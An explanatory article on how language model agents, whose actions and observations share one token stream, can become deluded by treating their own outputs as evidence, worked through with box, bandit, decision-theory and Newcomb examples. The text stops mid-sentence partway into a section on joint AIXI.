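# Language model agents with no separate action channel

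## How a language model agent reads and writes a single text

A language model agent is a computer program that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling a language model. The model writes some text, and the program acts on it, for example by running a command, then returns the result to the model as more text. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. The agent's actions and observations are part of one sequence of text, whereas a textbook agent sends actions through one channel and receives observations through another. The neural network that picks the language model agent's actions also predicts what follows them.

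Text is normally evidence about the person who wrote it and what that person knew. But much of the text a language model agent reads is its own earlier output, which affects what the agent can properly infer from it.

### Next-token prediction in a loop

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each stored as an integer that points to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, in the standard form that Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, set out:

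p(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The formula has no variable for who wrote a token, so a token that a user typed enters it in the same way as one that the model produced.

To generate text, software samples one token (draws it at random according to the model's probabilities), appends it to the sequence, and queries the model again with the longer sequence. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this process as repeating until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length.

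Sampling only produces text, so an agent needs a second loop around the sampling loop. A program usually called a scaffold, or harness, runs this second loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer on the version of Codex that runs on a user's own machine, describes one example. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine (such as the current folder) and the user's message. The model then generates a response. If the response is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format that the program recognises, the program carries out the request, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

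### An example transcript

In Bolin's example, the model uses `cat`, a command that prints a file, to read a project's README. The invented transcript below follows the same pattern. A user wants to know which port a server uses (the numbered address at which it accepts network connections), and the agent looks for the answer in a configuration file.

| Stretch | Text | Who wrote it | Kind of token |
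|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | You can run shell commands in the user's project folder. | The scaffold's developer | Observation |
| Question | Which port does the server listen on? | The user | Observation |
| Reasoning | The port is probably set in the server's config file. | The model | Action |
| Command | `cat config/server.toml` | The model | Action |
| File contents | `port = 8080` | Whoever wrote the file; the scaffold copied it in | Observation |
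| Answer | The server listens on port 8080. | The model | Action |

The second column, read from top to bottom, is the single token stream that holds the instructions, the model's output and everything that comes back to the model.

The last column sorts tokens by origin, regardless of content. An action token is one sampled from the model during the current run. An observation token is one that a user, a tool or the environment placed in the stream. Both terms are broader here than in ordinary speech. The reasoning changes nothing outside the computer, but it counts as action because the model produced it and it stays in the sequence, where it influences what comes later. If the model had guessed `port = 8080` without opening any file, the same characters would have been action tokens. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), the paper that poses the problem most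 directly for language models, makes the same distinction, treating tokens the model generates as actions and tokens the user provides as observations.

### Policy, world model and hidden variable

The history is everything in the stream up to a given point. A policy gives the probability of each action after a given history. After the user's question, for instance, the policy gives some probability to `cat config/server.toml` and some to `ls`, which would list the files in the folder. A world model gives the probability of the next observation after a history and an action. After the `cat` command, it divides its probability among `port = 8080`, other port numbers, and an error message for a missing file. A language model agent uses one next-token predictor as both policy and world model, although an engineer could build them as two separate pieces of software.

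A hidden variable, θ, is a fact that influenced the writers of the training text but is not in the text the model sees. In the example, θ could be where the project keeps its port setting. Language models learn partly from tutorials, forum posts and logs in which people type commands like this one, and those people mostly knew where their files were. Ortega and colleagues define θ broadly, as any information the human writers had and the model lacks. It can include a writer's intentions or emotional state, and may be something nobody has thought to name.

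Nobody has to specify θ in order to train a model. Training fits the next-token probabilities directly. An ideal predictor nevertheless gives the same answer as someone who reasons explicitly about θ:

p(next token | text) = Σ_θ p(next token | θ, text) · p(θ | text)

The prediction is an average of what would come next under each possible value of the hidden fact θ, with each value weighted by how probable the text so far makes it. These weights, p(θ | text), are a workable definition of a language model's "beliefs" about θ. This account is an idealisation, because real networks learn by gradually adjusting their parameters and do not explicitly track the probability of each hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) lists how to train networks that approximate this kind of inference robustly as an open problem.

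### Two ways to write down an agent and its world

Theorists have two notations for an agent that acts and observes in turn, and they differ in whether actions have probabilities.

In the first, actions are an input. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write this with a double bar, as P(observations || actions), which is the probability that the environment produces these observations when the agent takes these actions. The expression assigns no probability to the actions. They come from outside, and each series of actions has its own distribution over observations. As Ortega and colleagues point out, this is standard in control theory and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward). Choosing an action is like choosing which of several loaded dice to roll, in that the choice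 determines which probabilities apply but gives no evidence about how the dice are loaded.

*WanToFight* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working example, a model that generates the frames of a two-player fighting game from earlier frames and the players' key presses. The key presses enter through a separate pathway as a row of sixteen ones and zeros, and the model never has to predict them. *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that interactive game models generally work like this, in that they predict the result of an action that a player or outside controller supplies but do not choose actions themselves.

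The second notation is a joint model, P(actions, observations), in which an action is one more thing to predict. Over two rounds, with actions a and observations o, it factors into

P(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) = P(a₁) · P(o₁ | a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁, o₁) · P(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂)

Meulemans and colleagues call the factors for actions the self-model and the factors for observations the environment model. They also note the resemblance to current foundation models, whose next token may be either an observation from the world or an action of the agent. As an example of how the notations differ, suppose there is one round with two possible commands and two possible results. The first notation needs two distributions, one for each command, and each sums to 1. The joint model also covers how likely each command is, so it has a single distribution that sums to 1 over all four combinations.

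Each form is easy to convert into the other. Wyeth and Hutter turn a joint model into an environment by keeping the observation factors and dropping the action factors, which here are P(a₁) and P(a₂ | a₁, o₁). To go the other way, they multiply the environment by any policy, even one that picks actions uniformly at random. The two notations are nearly interchangeable for an agent that already has the right model of its world.

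The two set-ups differ when the agent is uncertain and keeps a weight on each of several hypotheses about its situation. In the equations that Meulemans and colleagues give for the first set-up, the weights change once per turn, when the observation arrives. In their joint set-up, the weights change twice, once when the agent's own action appears in the history and again when the observation does. The agent's action can therefore shift its view of the environment before the environment has responded.

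The additional shift makes no difference unless the hypotheses link actions to observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the starting weights treat the agent's policy and the environment as independent, then dropping the action factors gives back a mixture of environments of the first kind, up to a constant factor. Both papers prove their results for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but the independence condition also applies to ordinary text, which violates it. For example, where a project keeps its settings affects both the path a developer types and what the computer prints in reply.

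### What "no separate action channel" means

A language model agent has no separate action channel in the following exact sense.

1. Actions and observations share one vocabulary. The characters `8080` in the file contents and in the answer come from the same stock of tokens, and nothing in the tokens themselves distinguishes the copy that came from the file from the copy that the model wrote.
2. Past actions return as context. After the file has been read, the input to the model contains the reasoning and the command as well as the result. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.
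3. One network predicts both. The network that gave a probability to the command can also give one to every token of the file contents, although the scaffold has no use for that forecast, since the real file supplies the text.

Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the program resends the conversation each time instead of relying on the server to store it. At each later step, the model reads its earlier decisions as text, along with the rest of the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary that became the new input, so the model's own text could replace the file contents it had read earlier.

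Ortega and colleagues describe the design in general terms as a single function that takes the whole past as input and treats actions and observations the same way, as symbols.

A model can predict both observations and actions and still have a separate action channel. Guo and colleagues propose a game-playing model that generates future frames together with keyboard and mouse actions, in two linked branches. Its actions are settings for keys and pointer movement rather than entries in a vocabulary shared with the frames, and the history it carries forward consists of the frames it has seen.

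The scaffold, the program surrounding the model, records exactly which tokens it sampled from the model and which it inserted itself. Codex, for example, stores a command and its output as two items of different types, linked by an identifier. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents of this sort as a learned predictive core (the model) joined to an engineered runtime (the scaffold), which parses the core's text, runs the tools and enforces permissions. The model receives information from the scaffold's records only if the scaffold writes it into the text. Scaffolds mark authorship with role tags, which are special tokens that label a stretch of text as the user's, the model's or a tool's. But role tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, and the model must learn to use them.

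As an alternative to a single sequence, Su and colleagues train models on several parallel streams, one for each role. The outside world fills the input streams, the model fills the output streams, and a learned marker added to every token identifies its stream. They stress that current coding agents still pass everything through one sequence. An agent's scaffold can therefore have an explicit action interface even though the network has no separate action channel.

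### Conditioning or intervening

When the model has written `cat config/server.toml` in the transcript and no output has come back yet, the command should not raise the probability that the file exists, because the model only guessed a plausible path. The same command typed by one of the project's developers should raise it, since a person who knows the project would hardly ask for a file that isn't there.

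Conditioning on an action means updating on it like any other evidence, including drawing inferences about what caused it. Intervening means treating the action as set from outside, written do(a), so that it carries no information about its causes. A model should condition on a developer's command. For the model's own command, Ortega and colleagues argue that only intervening is correct, and that a model which conditions on its own output will treat its guesses as facts. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately design their theoretical agents to condition on their own actions, partly because an agent's choice can be real evidence about what similar agents will do, and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. This raises the questions of which update a language model agent actually makes when its own output returns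 as context, and which it should make.

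## What changes when the model counts its own action as evidence

### Two boxes and an expert

Ortega and colleagues use a simple example to argue for intervening. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The hidden variable θ is the number of the box with the prize, and both values have probability 1/2. An expert knows θ and always opens the box with the prize. Suppose an engineer records the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not θ, over many rounds, and then fits a joint model to these records.

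The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model assigns probability 1 to θ = 1 and forecasts a prize. This forecast is always right.

Now the engineer lets the model choose a box. The model has no information about θ, so it samples either box with equal probability. Suppose it samples box 1. If it conditions on that choice, it makes the inference that was valid for the expert, who opens box 1 only when the prize is there. It therefore computes P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and forecasts a prize with certainty. Had it sampled box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. But the box it opens contains the frog half the time. This is self-delusion, in which the model forms a belief about a hidden variable by treating its own action as an informed writer's. If the model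 instead treats its choice as an intervention, its belief that θ = 1 stays at 1/2 and it correctly forecasts a prize with probability 1/2.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) stress in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind removes this mistake, because the inference from action to θ is correct for the experts in the data. It goes wrong only when someone without the expert's knowledge takes the action.

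### The factor that intervening drops

After an action a and an observation o, the two updates are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for each value of θ and divides by the total, so that the beliefs sum to 1. The formulas differ in one factor, P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. The formula for intervening leaves it out. Both formulas include P(o | θ, a), so an agent that intervenes still learns from what happens after it acts.

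In the two-box problem, suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Intervening gives the sensible answer, that the prize is in box 2, but conditioning gives no answer, because the right-hand side is zero for both values of θ. If the prize were in box 1, there would be no frog there, and if it were in box 2, the expert would not have opened box 1, so this history never occurs in the model's training data.

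An agent that treats its action as an intervention can still draw conclusions about what the action causes. As Ortega and colleagues point out, this requires knowing what causes what. In the two-box problem, the prize is in place before anyone chooses, so the choice is no evidence of where it is. If the choice instead determined where the prize went, do(a) would fix θ, and the agent should be certain of it. A coding agent meets both cases. Its guess that a server listens on port 8080 is no evidence about the existing configuration, but after it runs a command that writes `port = 8080` into the configuration file, it has good reason to believe that the file contains that line.

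### A five-armed bandit by hand

Real experts make mistakes and real observations are noisy. To model this, Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines (the arms) that pay out at different rates. The player has to find the best arm by playing. There are five arms, and θ is the best arm's number. The expert knows θ but pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25.

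An agent that imitates this expert without knowing θ starts with a belief of 0.20 in each arm. Suppose its first action is to pull arm 3, and it gets no reward.

| | Arm 3 is best | One particular other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conditioning: product | 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 | 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 |
| Conditioning: new belief | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Intervening: product | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.050 | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.150 |
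| Intervening: new belief | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The failed pull is evidence against arm 3, but the conditioning agent ends up more confident in arm 3 than it was at the start. Its probability of pulling arm 3 again rises from 0.20 to 0.27, while the intervening agent's falls to 0.14.

The expert pulls an arm six times as often when it is the best, so under conditioning each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3, rather than any one other arm, is the best by 6. The result of the pull then multiplies those odds by 3 if there was a reward and by 1/3 if there was none. A rewarded pull therefore multiplies the odds by 18, and a failed pull still doubles them. The conditioning agent can't become less confident in the arm it has just pulled, whatever the result, so it loses confidence in arm 3 only when it happens to pull another arm.

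When the agent counts its own actions as evidence, rewards are usually too weak to correct a wrong belief. Suppose the agent is almost sure that arm 3 is best when arm 1 really is. It copies the erratic expert, so it pulls arm 3 about 60% of the time and arm 1 about 10% of the time. The odds it gives arm 3 against arm 1 then grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round (the geometric mean over its pulls and their rewards). For an intervening agent with the same wrong belief, those odds fall by about a third per round.

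The paper shows three sample runs of twenty rounds for each kind of agent. Arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. In one conditioning run, the agent pulled arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 for the remaining eighteen rounds, collecting five rewards and never trying arm 1. In another, the agent settled on arm 2, which it pulled fourteen times, and tried arm 1 once. In the third, the agent switched between arms 2 and 1 for five rounds and then pulled arm 1 for the remaining fifteen, so conditioning can also settle on the best arm. The three intervening agents tried more arms early on and pulled arm 1 fourteen, eight and twelve times. In their last five rounds, they chose it five, five and four times. Six runs are too few to measure the difference between the two kinds of agent, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

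The intervening agent's strategy is called Thompson sampling in reinforcement learning. The agent draws a value of θ at random according to its current beliefs, does what the expert would do if that value were true, and updates its beliefs only on the result. Sampling an action directly from the predictive model is equivalent to this procedure for choosing an action. The conditioning agent mistakenly treats the resulting action as evidence that the drawn value was correct.

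Language models that play bandit-like games show a similar pattern. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language model agents chose over fifty rounds which of two peers to delegate a task to. Across thirty runs, they mostly settled on one peer within the first few rounds and picked it nearly every time, and it was often the worse one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a bias towards whichever action appears most often in the context, even when its reward is low. Neither result shows that conditioning is the cause, because a model that simply continued repetitive text would make the same choices without any belief about which option was better.

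### What the formulas leave open about real networks

The bandit calculation describes an ideal predictor. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested how closely trained networks match one. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on many bandit problems, then checked two properties that any exact Bayesian agent of the kind they define must have. First, shuffling the order of past pulls and rewards should leave the next choice unchanged, because the order carries no information in their bandits. Second, if the model generates many continuations of the game from its own predictions, its choice probabilities after those continuations should average out to its present ones. The networks consistently failed the tests, even where their results closely tracked Thompson sampling. The formulas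 therefore give the direction in which a good predictor errs, but the size of a particular network's error has to be measured by experiment.

An ideal model that conditions on its own actions would still satisfy the averaging property. In the two-box problem, it becomes certain of box 1 in half of its runs and of box 2 in the other half, so its average belief remains 1/2. This holds in general, because when the model samples a from its own P(a), averaging P(θ | a) over the samples gives back P(θ). Self-delusion makes the model confident in an answer it drew at random, without pushing it towards any particular answer, so averages over many runs would not reveal the error.

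### The same formulas for text

To carry the formulas over to text, Ortega and colleagues take the shortest case, in which a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂, the user writes x₃, and the model has to predict x₄. A model that conditions on everything it reads has the beliefs

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

while a model that intervenes on its own word has

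P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

As in the bandit case, the factor for the model's own contribution, x₂, drops out. But x₂ still appears in the factor for the user's reply, x₃, because the model has to interpret a "no" differently depending on what it has just asserted.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked about a research paper and, unsure who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". At the next token, its input contains a sentence naming Maxwell as the author. In the training text, people who wrote such sentences generally knew who the author was, so the model infers that Maxwell wrote the paper and bases what it writes next on that.

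A hypothetical example shows how large the jump can be. Suppose the model starts with a 5% belief that Maxwell wrote the paper. Suppose also that people writing about a paper by Maxwell name him 90% of the time, and that people writing about a paper by someone else name him by mistake 0.5% of the time. An ideal predictor would then write "Maxwell" in about 5% of its answers. In each of those, conditioning on the name would raise its belief from 5% to about 90%, although all that happened in between was that the model sampled an unlikely word.

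The paper by Ortega and colleagues opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The user corrects it, saying there are tacos. The assistant agrees but goes back to cheeseburgers when the user asks again. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's own sentences, which stay in the context and count as evidence about the menu alongside what the user said.

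Douglas and colleagues also produced the delusion in a very small network trained to play a game rather than write prose. The player has to set fifteen switches to match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The network learned from records of experts who knew the whole code, so every flip of the last five switches in those records was correct. When the network played, it could only guess those five, but it still predicted that its guesses would be right. The gap between its forecast and the truth was 1.39, where 0 is a perfect match. After retraining on its own games, the network largely stopped predicting that its guesses would be right, and the gap fell to 0.18. Its success rate at finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

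### The right update depends on the author

Conditioning and intervening can look like two rival rules, with a choice to make between them. They are special cases of one. Let h be the history before a piece of text a, and let w stand for whoever actually wrote a. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | h, a, w) ∝ P(θ | h) · P(a | θ, h, w)

where w is independent of θ given h, as when the scaffold has simply recorded who wrote the text. The last factor is the likelihood, the probability that this author would have written a if θ were true. For the expert at the boxes it is 1 when θ matches the opened box and 0 otherwise, so the choice settles the matter. An author who knew only h, and who used nothing else except random numbers unrelated to θ, would have written a with the same probability whatever θ was. The likelihood is then constant in θ and cancels when the beliefs are scaled to sum to 1, which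 leaves P(θ | h), the belief that do(a) gives. Intervening on one's own action is ordinary conditioning with the right author in the formula.

The exception is a θ that concerns the author, such as what another copy of the same model will do.

The same dependence on the author appears in problems much older than language models. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 out of three, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) uses this puzzle to show that conditioning only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3 gives the wrong answer, 1/2 for each remaining door, while conditioning in a model that includes the host's procedure gives the right one. Under the usual rules, the host never opens the contestant's door or the car's. He opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, and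 always if it is behind door 2, so door 2 now has probability 2/3.

Suppose instead that a stagehand who doesn't know where the car is opens one of the other two doors at random, and it happens to be door 3, with a goat behind it. The contestant sees the same events as in the first version, but the stagehand would have opened door 3 with probability 1/2 wherever the car was. That factor cancels, so only the goat counts as evidence, and 1/2 for each remaining door is now correct.

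Versions of the same mistake occur in imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes learners that keep repeating an action. The expert can see something that the learner cannot, so the expert's actions are correlated over time. A learner that takes a random first action but treats it as the expert's is therefore likely to repeat it. The paper traces this to a false assumption about who produced the history. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats self-delusion together with a better-known failure, in which a driving program trained on images of the road and the dashboard learns to brake whenever the brake light is already on. It models both failures as effects of a hidden factor that influences what the learner sees and what the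 expert does next.

A next-token predictor usually can't determine for certain who produced a text, so it has to average over the possible authors. In the bandit, suppose the agent assigns probability q to the erratic expert having made the first pull, and 1 − q to an uninformed player having picked an arm at random. After the failed pull of arm 3, its belief in arm 3 is 0.33 if q = 1 and 0.08 if q = 0, as before. If q = 1/2, it is 0.18, slightly below the starting value of 0.20. So a model could condition on every token, as its training encourages, and still come close to the correct update, provided that the context identified which tokens were its own and the model had learned how little information their author had. Whether current models have learned this would have to be tested.

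### Learning from one's own reasoning

Taken at face value, the argument for intervening seems to forbid something that works. Language models often answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, describe this reasoning as "self-conditioning". They write s for the question together with everything that the model has written so far, and Y for the answer, and they measure the value of step t as the amount by which it reduces the model's uncertainty:

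Δₜ = H(Y | sₜ₋₁) − H(Y | sₜ)

H is entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. When the model has no tools, nothing from outside enters the text, so its own steps are its only new evidence. If those steps should never change its beliefs, every Δₜ should be zero and writing the steps would be pointless.

Counting its own action as evidence would be pointless for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that nothing computed from data can carry more information about a quantity than the data does. For example, a question asking for the product of 17 and 24 already implies the answer. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such theorems mislead about real systems because they assume unlimited computation. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that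 stretches a small random seed into a long string that no practical test can tell from true randomness. The string contains no more information than the seed by the classical measure, but it contains far more for an observer with limited computing time, because that observer cannot work back to the seed.

A language model is such an observer. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to reach in one step a result that it can reach in twenty written steps. When it writes "17 × 24 = 408", its calculation depends on the true product, so it is likely to write 408 if the product is 408 and unlikely to if the product is anything else. Because this likelihood varies with the unknown product, the model should, by the general rule, update on what it wrote. It should weight that evidence according to its own error rate at multiplication, which may be higher than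 that of the people whose arithmetic it learned from.

The guess about Maxwell is different. If nothing in the question or in the network's stored knowledge points to the author, further reasoning produces no evidence about him, and the likelihood stays constant. Both kinds of sentence can appear in the same paragraph of reasoning, in the same confident style, so a rule to condition on all reasoning tokens, or on none, would be wrong for some of them.

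Many steps lie between a calculation and a guess, because they draw on facts that the network learned in training but has never put together. Prystawski (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied training data in which closely related variables appear together and distant ones do not. A model may have seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. For a simple version of this case he proved that reasoning through the intermediate variable gives a less biased estimate than answering directly. The gain comes from the identity

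P(C | A) = Σ_B P(B | A) · P(C | B)

which holds when A affects C only through B. The sum runs over all values of B, whereas a single written chain of reasoning contains just one sampled value and continues as if it were established. Averaged over many chains, the estimate improves. Within one chain, a badly sampled B misleads every later step. The same written step can thus make the model more accurate on average and deluded in a particular run.

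Kim and colleagues observed something like this in older open Qwen models. They collected eight attempts at each of 600 mathematics problems and had GPT-5 judge the results. Between 50% and 83% of the wrong answers showed some kind of breakdown, often with each step still following plausibly from the one before. The models corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of attempts, nearly always after an obvious contradiction. When the researchers cut failed attempts short and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of them then reached the right answer. The phrase contains no mathematical information, so its effect is consistent with the models relying too heavily on their earlier steps, though it may simply trigger a habit of rechecking learned from text that contains such phrases.

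Models tuned for reasoning express unprompted doubt about their steps more often, but not very accurately. In four such models, only about a quarter of the corrections that began from doubt alone were to solutions that were actually going wrong. A model that used the right likelihood would be less confident in its guesses than in its calculations.

### When the two updates agree

If the imitator can see θ, the location of the prize, it will open the right box. It can't be deluded about θ, because its own choice adds nothing to what it already knows. Conditioning on that choice and intervening on it then give the same forecast.

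The two updates also converge when observations reveal θ. How close they get depends on the strength of the evidence from the observation relative to the false evidence from the action. In the original bandit, the action counts for a factor of 6 and the reward for a factor of 3, so the action outweighs the reward. Suppose instead that the best arm gave a reward with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05. A failed pull would then count against the arm by a factor of 19, and the belief in arm 3 would fall from 0.20 to about 0.07 under conditioning and 0.01 under intervening. The beliefs would still differ, but both agents would move on to other arms. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains, but serious where observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more.

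A coding agent can often check its guesses directly. Once it has opened the configuration file and read `port = 8080`, its earlier belief about the port hardly matters. But the agent decides whether to open the file, and it has less reason to do so if it already treats its own guess as fact.

The difference also disappears if the actions in the training data were chosen using only information that the data contain. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such data compliant, meaning that, given the history so far, the probability of each recorded action is the same whatever the hidden task is. The paper trains a transformer to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards, and proves that, for an ideally trained model, all compliant records with the same coverage lead to the same predictions. Random play and learning algorithms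 that use only what they have observed produce compliant data, but an expert who knows the task does not. A model trained on records that included expert demonstrations behaved differently from the original, and did better on new records that also contained expert choices. Counting those choices as evidence was correct because the expert knew the task.

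## Choosing actions with a model that also predicts the agent

Unlike an agent that samples its actions from a language model, some planning programs compare the model's forecasts of what each candidate action would lead to, then take the action with the best forecast. In the two-box problem, such a planner would forecast a guaranteed prize from either box, because the expert in the training records always found one. So writing a candidate action into the text can distort the forecast before the action is taken.

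### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theory has two standard rules for an agent whose action may be linked to a hidden variable θ. Under both, the agent multiplies the value of each possible observation by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. The rules differ in the probability. In the notation used here, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define it as

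evidential: P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a)

causal: P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ)

Evidential decision theory conditions on a candidate action a, using the beliefs about θ that the agent would have if it learned it had taken a. Causal decision theory treats a as an intervention, so it uses the agent's current beliefs about θ. A next-token predictor directly gives the conditional probability P(o | a), so a planner that picks the continuation that looks best follows the evidential rule, even if its designer did not intend this.

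Newcomb's problem is the classic case where the two rules recommend different actions. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent starts out thinking the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Under the evidential rule, the expected payoff is $990,000 for the opaque box alone and $11,000 for both, so the agent takes the opaque box alone. Under the causal rule, the chance of a full box stays at 1/2 whichever action the agent takes. The expected payoffs are then $500,000 for the opaque box alone and $501,000 for both, so the agent takes both. With these payoffs, an agent using the evidential rule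 takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions of the problem are common, for example when an employer predicts whether an applicant is trustworthy, and that a predictor with access to an AI system's source code could do far better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a problem in which the evidential rule does worse. A parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. An agent following the evidential rule refuses to pet a kitten, even though it would enjoy doing so, because petting is evidence of infection. Petting doesn't cause the infection, so the agent gains nothing by refusing. They judge a rule by how well its followers do, and by that standard neither rule gets both problems right.

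The same error can easily arise with ordinary computer logs. In an invented example, 5% of machines have a failing disk. Engineers run a repair command on 80% of the failing machines and 1% of the healthy ones. A failing disk loses data 50% of the time without the repair and 20% of the time with it, and healthy disks lose nothing. In the logs, data loss occurs on about 16% of the machines that were repaired and about 0.5% of those that weren't. A planner that uses these forecasts on a machine whose disk condition is unknown will skip the repair, even though the repair would lower the risk of data loss from 2.5% to 1%.

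The error comes from treating the planner's command as if an engineer had issued it. The engineers ran the command because they had seen signs of trouble, but the planner had seen none. The planner is equally likely to issue the command whether or not the disk is failing, so with the correct likelihood, P(θ | a) equals P(θ) and the two rules agree. In Newcomb's problem they still disagree after this correction, because the predictor studied this particular agent, which makes the agent's choice evidence about the box.

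### Rules for a sequence of choices

An agent that acts many times has past and future actions to think about as well as the next one. In the causal rule that Everitt and colleagues give for this setting, the intervention covers only the action under consideration:

P(oₜ | h, do(aₜ)) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ)

The history h includes the agent's earlier actions, and P(θ | h) treats them as evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues leave out the factor for each of these actions. The table shows how much this matters in the five-armed bandit of the previous section. It gives the predicted chance of an immediate reward under each rule, before any pull and after the agent has pulled arm 3 and received nothing.

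| Rule | First pull, any arm | Next pull, arm 3 again | Next pull, another arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Causal, for the next action only | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Intervening on every action of its own | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An agent that wanted the best immediate reward would go back to the arm that had just failed, whether it used the evidential rule or the causal one. It would switch arms only if it also intervened on its past pull. Causal decision theory in this sequential form therefore does not prevent self-delusion.

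Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model is accurate, including the probabilities it assigns to the agent's own actions in each hidden state. Under that assumption, past actions are legitimate evidence about the hidden state, so the framework is not mistaken. The assumption fails in the bandit because the model's action probabilities describe the expert, not the agent.

The evidential rule has two versions, depending on whether the agent also treats its future actions as evidence. Under what Everitt and colleagues call the action-evidential rule, the agent updates only on the action it is about to take. Under the policy-evidential rule, it updates on what it would do in every situation it might meet. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, before it knows whether it will come across a kitten. The policy-evidential agent already knows that it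 would not pet one, so it infers that it is probably healthy and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor because it does not have that evidence yet.

Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look inside Newcomb's opaque box in advance, because once they knew the contents they would take both boxes. A causal agent has no reason to avoid looking, since it will take both boxes anyway. But if offered the chance before the prediction, it will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both, because the contract changes the prediction.

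The paper's most relevant result for language models is that the two evidential rules depend only on the probabilities of visible actions and observations, while the causal rule also depends on which uncertainty the modeller assigns to the hidden variable and which to chance. Merging all of a model's hidden states into one leaves every visible probability unchanged, so the evidential agents choose as before. The causal agent may choose differently, because with only one hidden state its rule becomes the same as the action-evidential one. A next-token predictor gives visible probabilities but no labelled hidden states, so causal planning with it requires adding a causal model. Everitt and colleagues note that there is no general principle for dividing the uncertainty.

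### Joint AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It plans with a weighted mixture of all the environments that computer programs can describe, in which simpler ones start with more weight. It needs unlimited computing power, so it serves as an ideal for theorists and not as a design. Actions enter its environments as input. Wyeth and Hutter removed this separate input and studied the result, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses νᵢ are distributions over the whole sequence of actions and observations, and it plans with the forecasts

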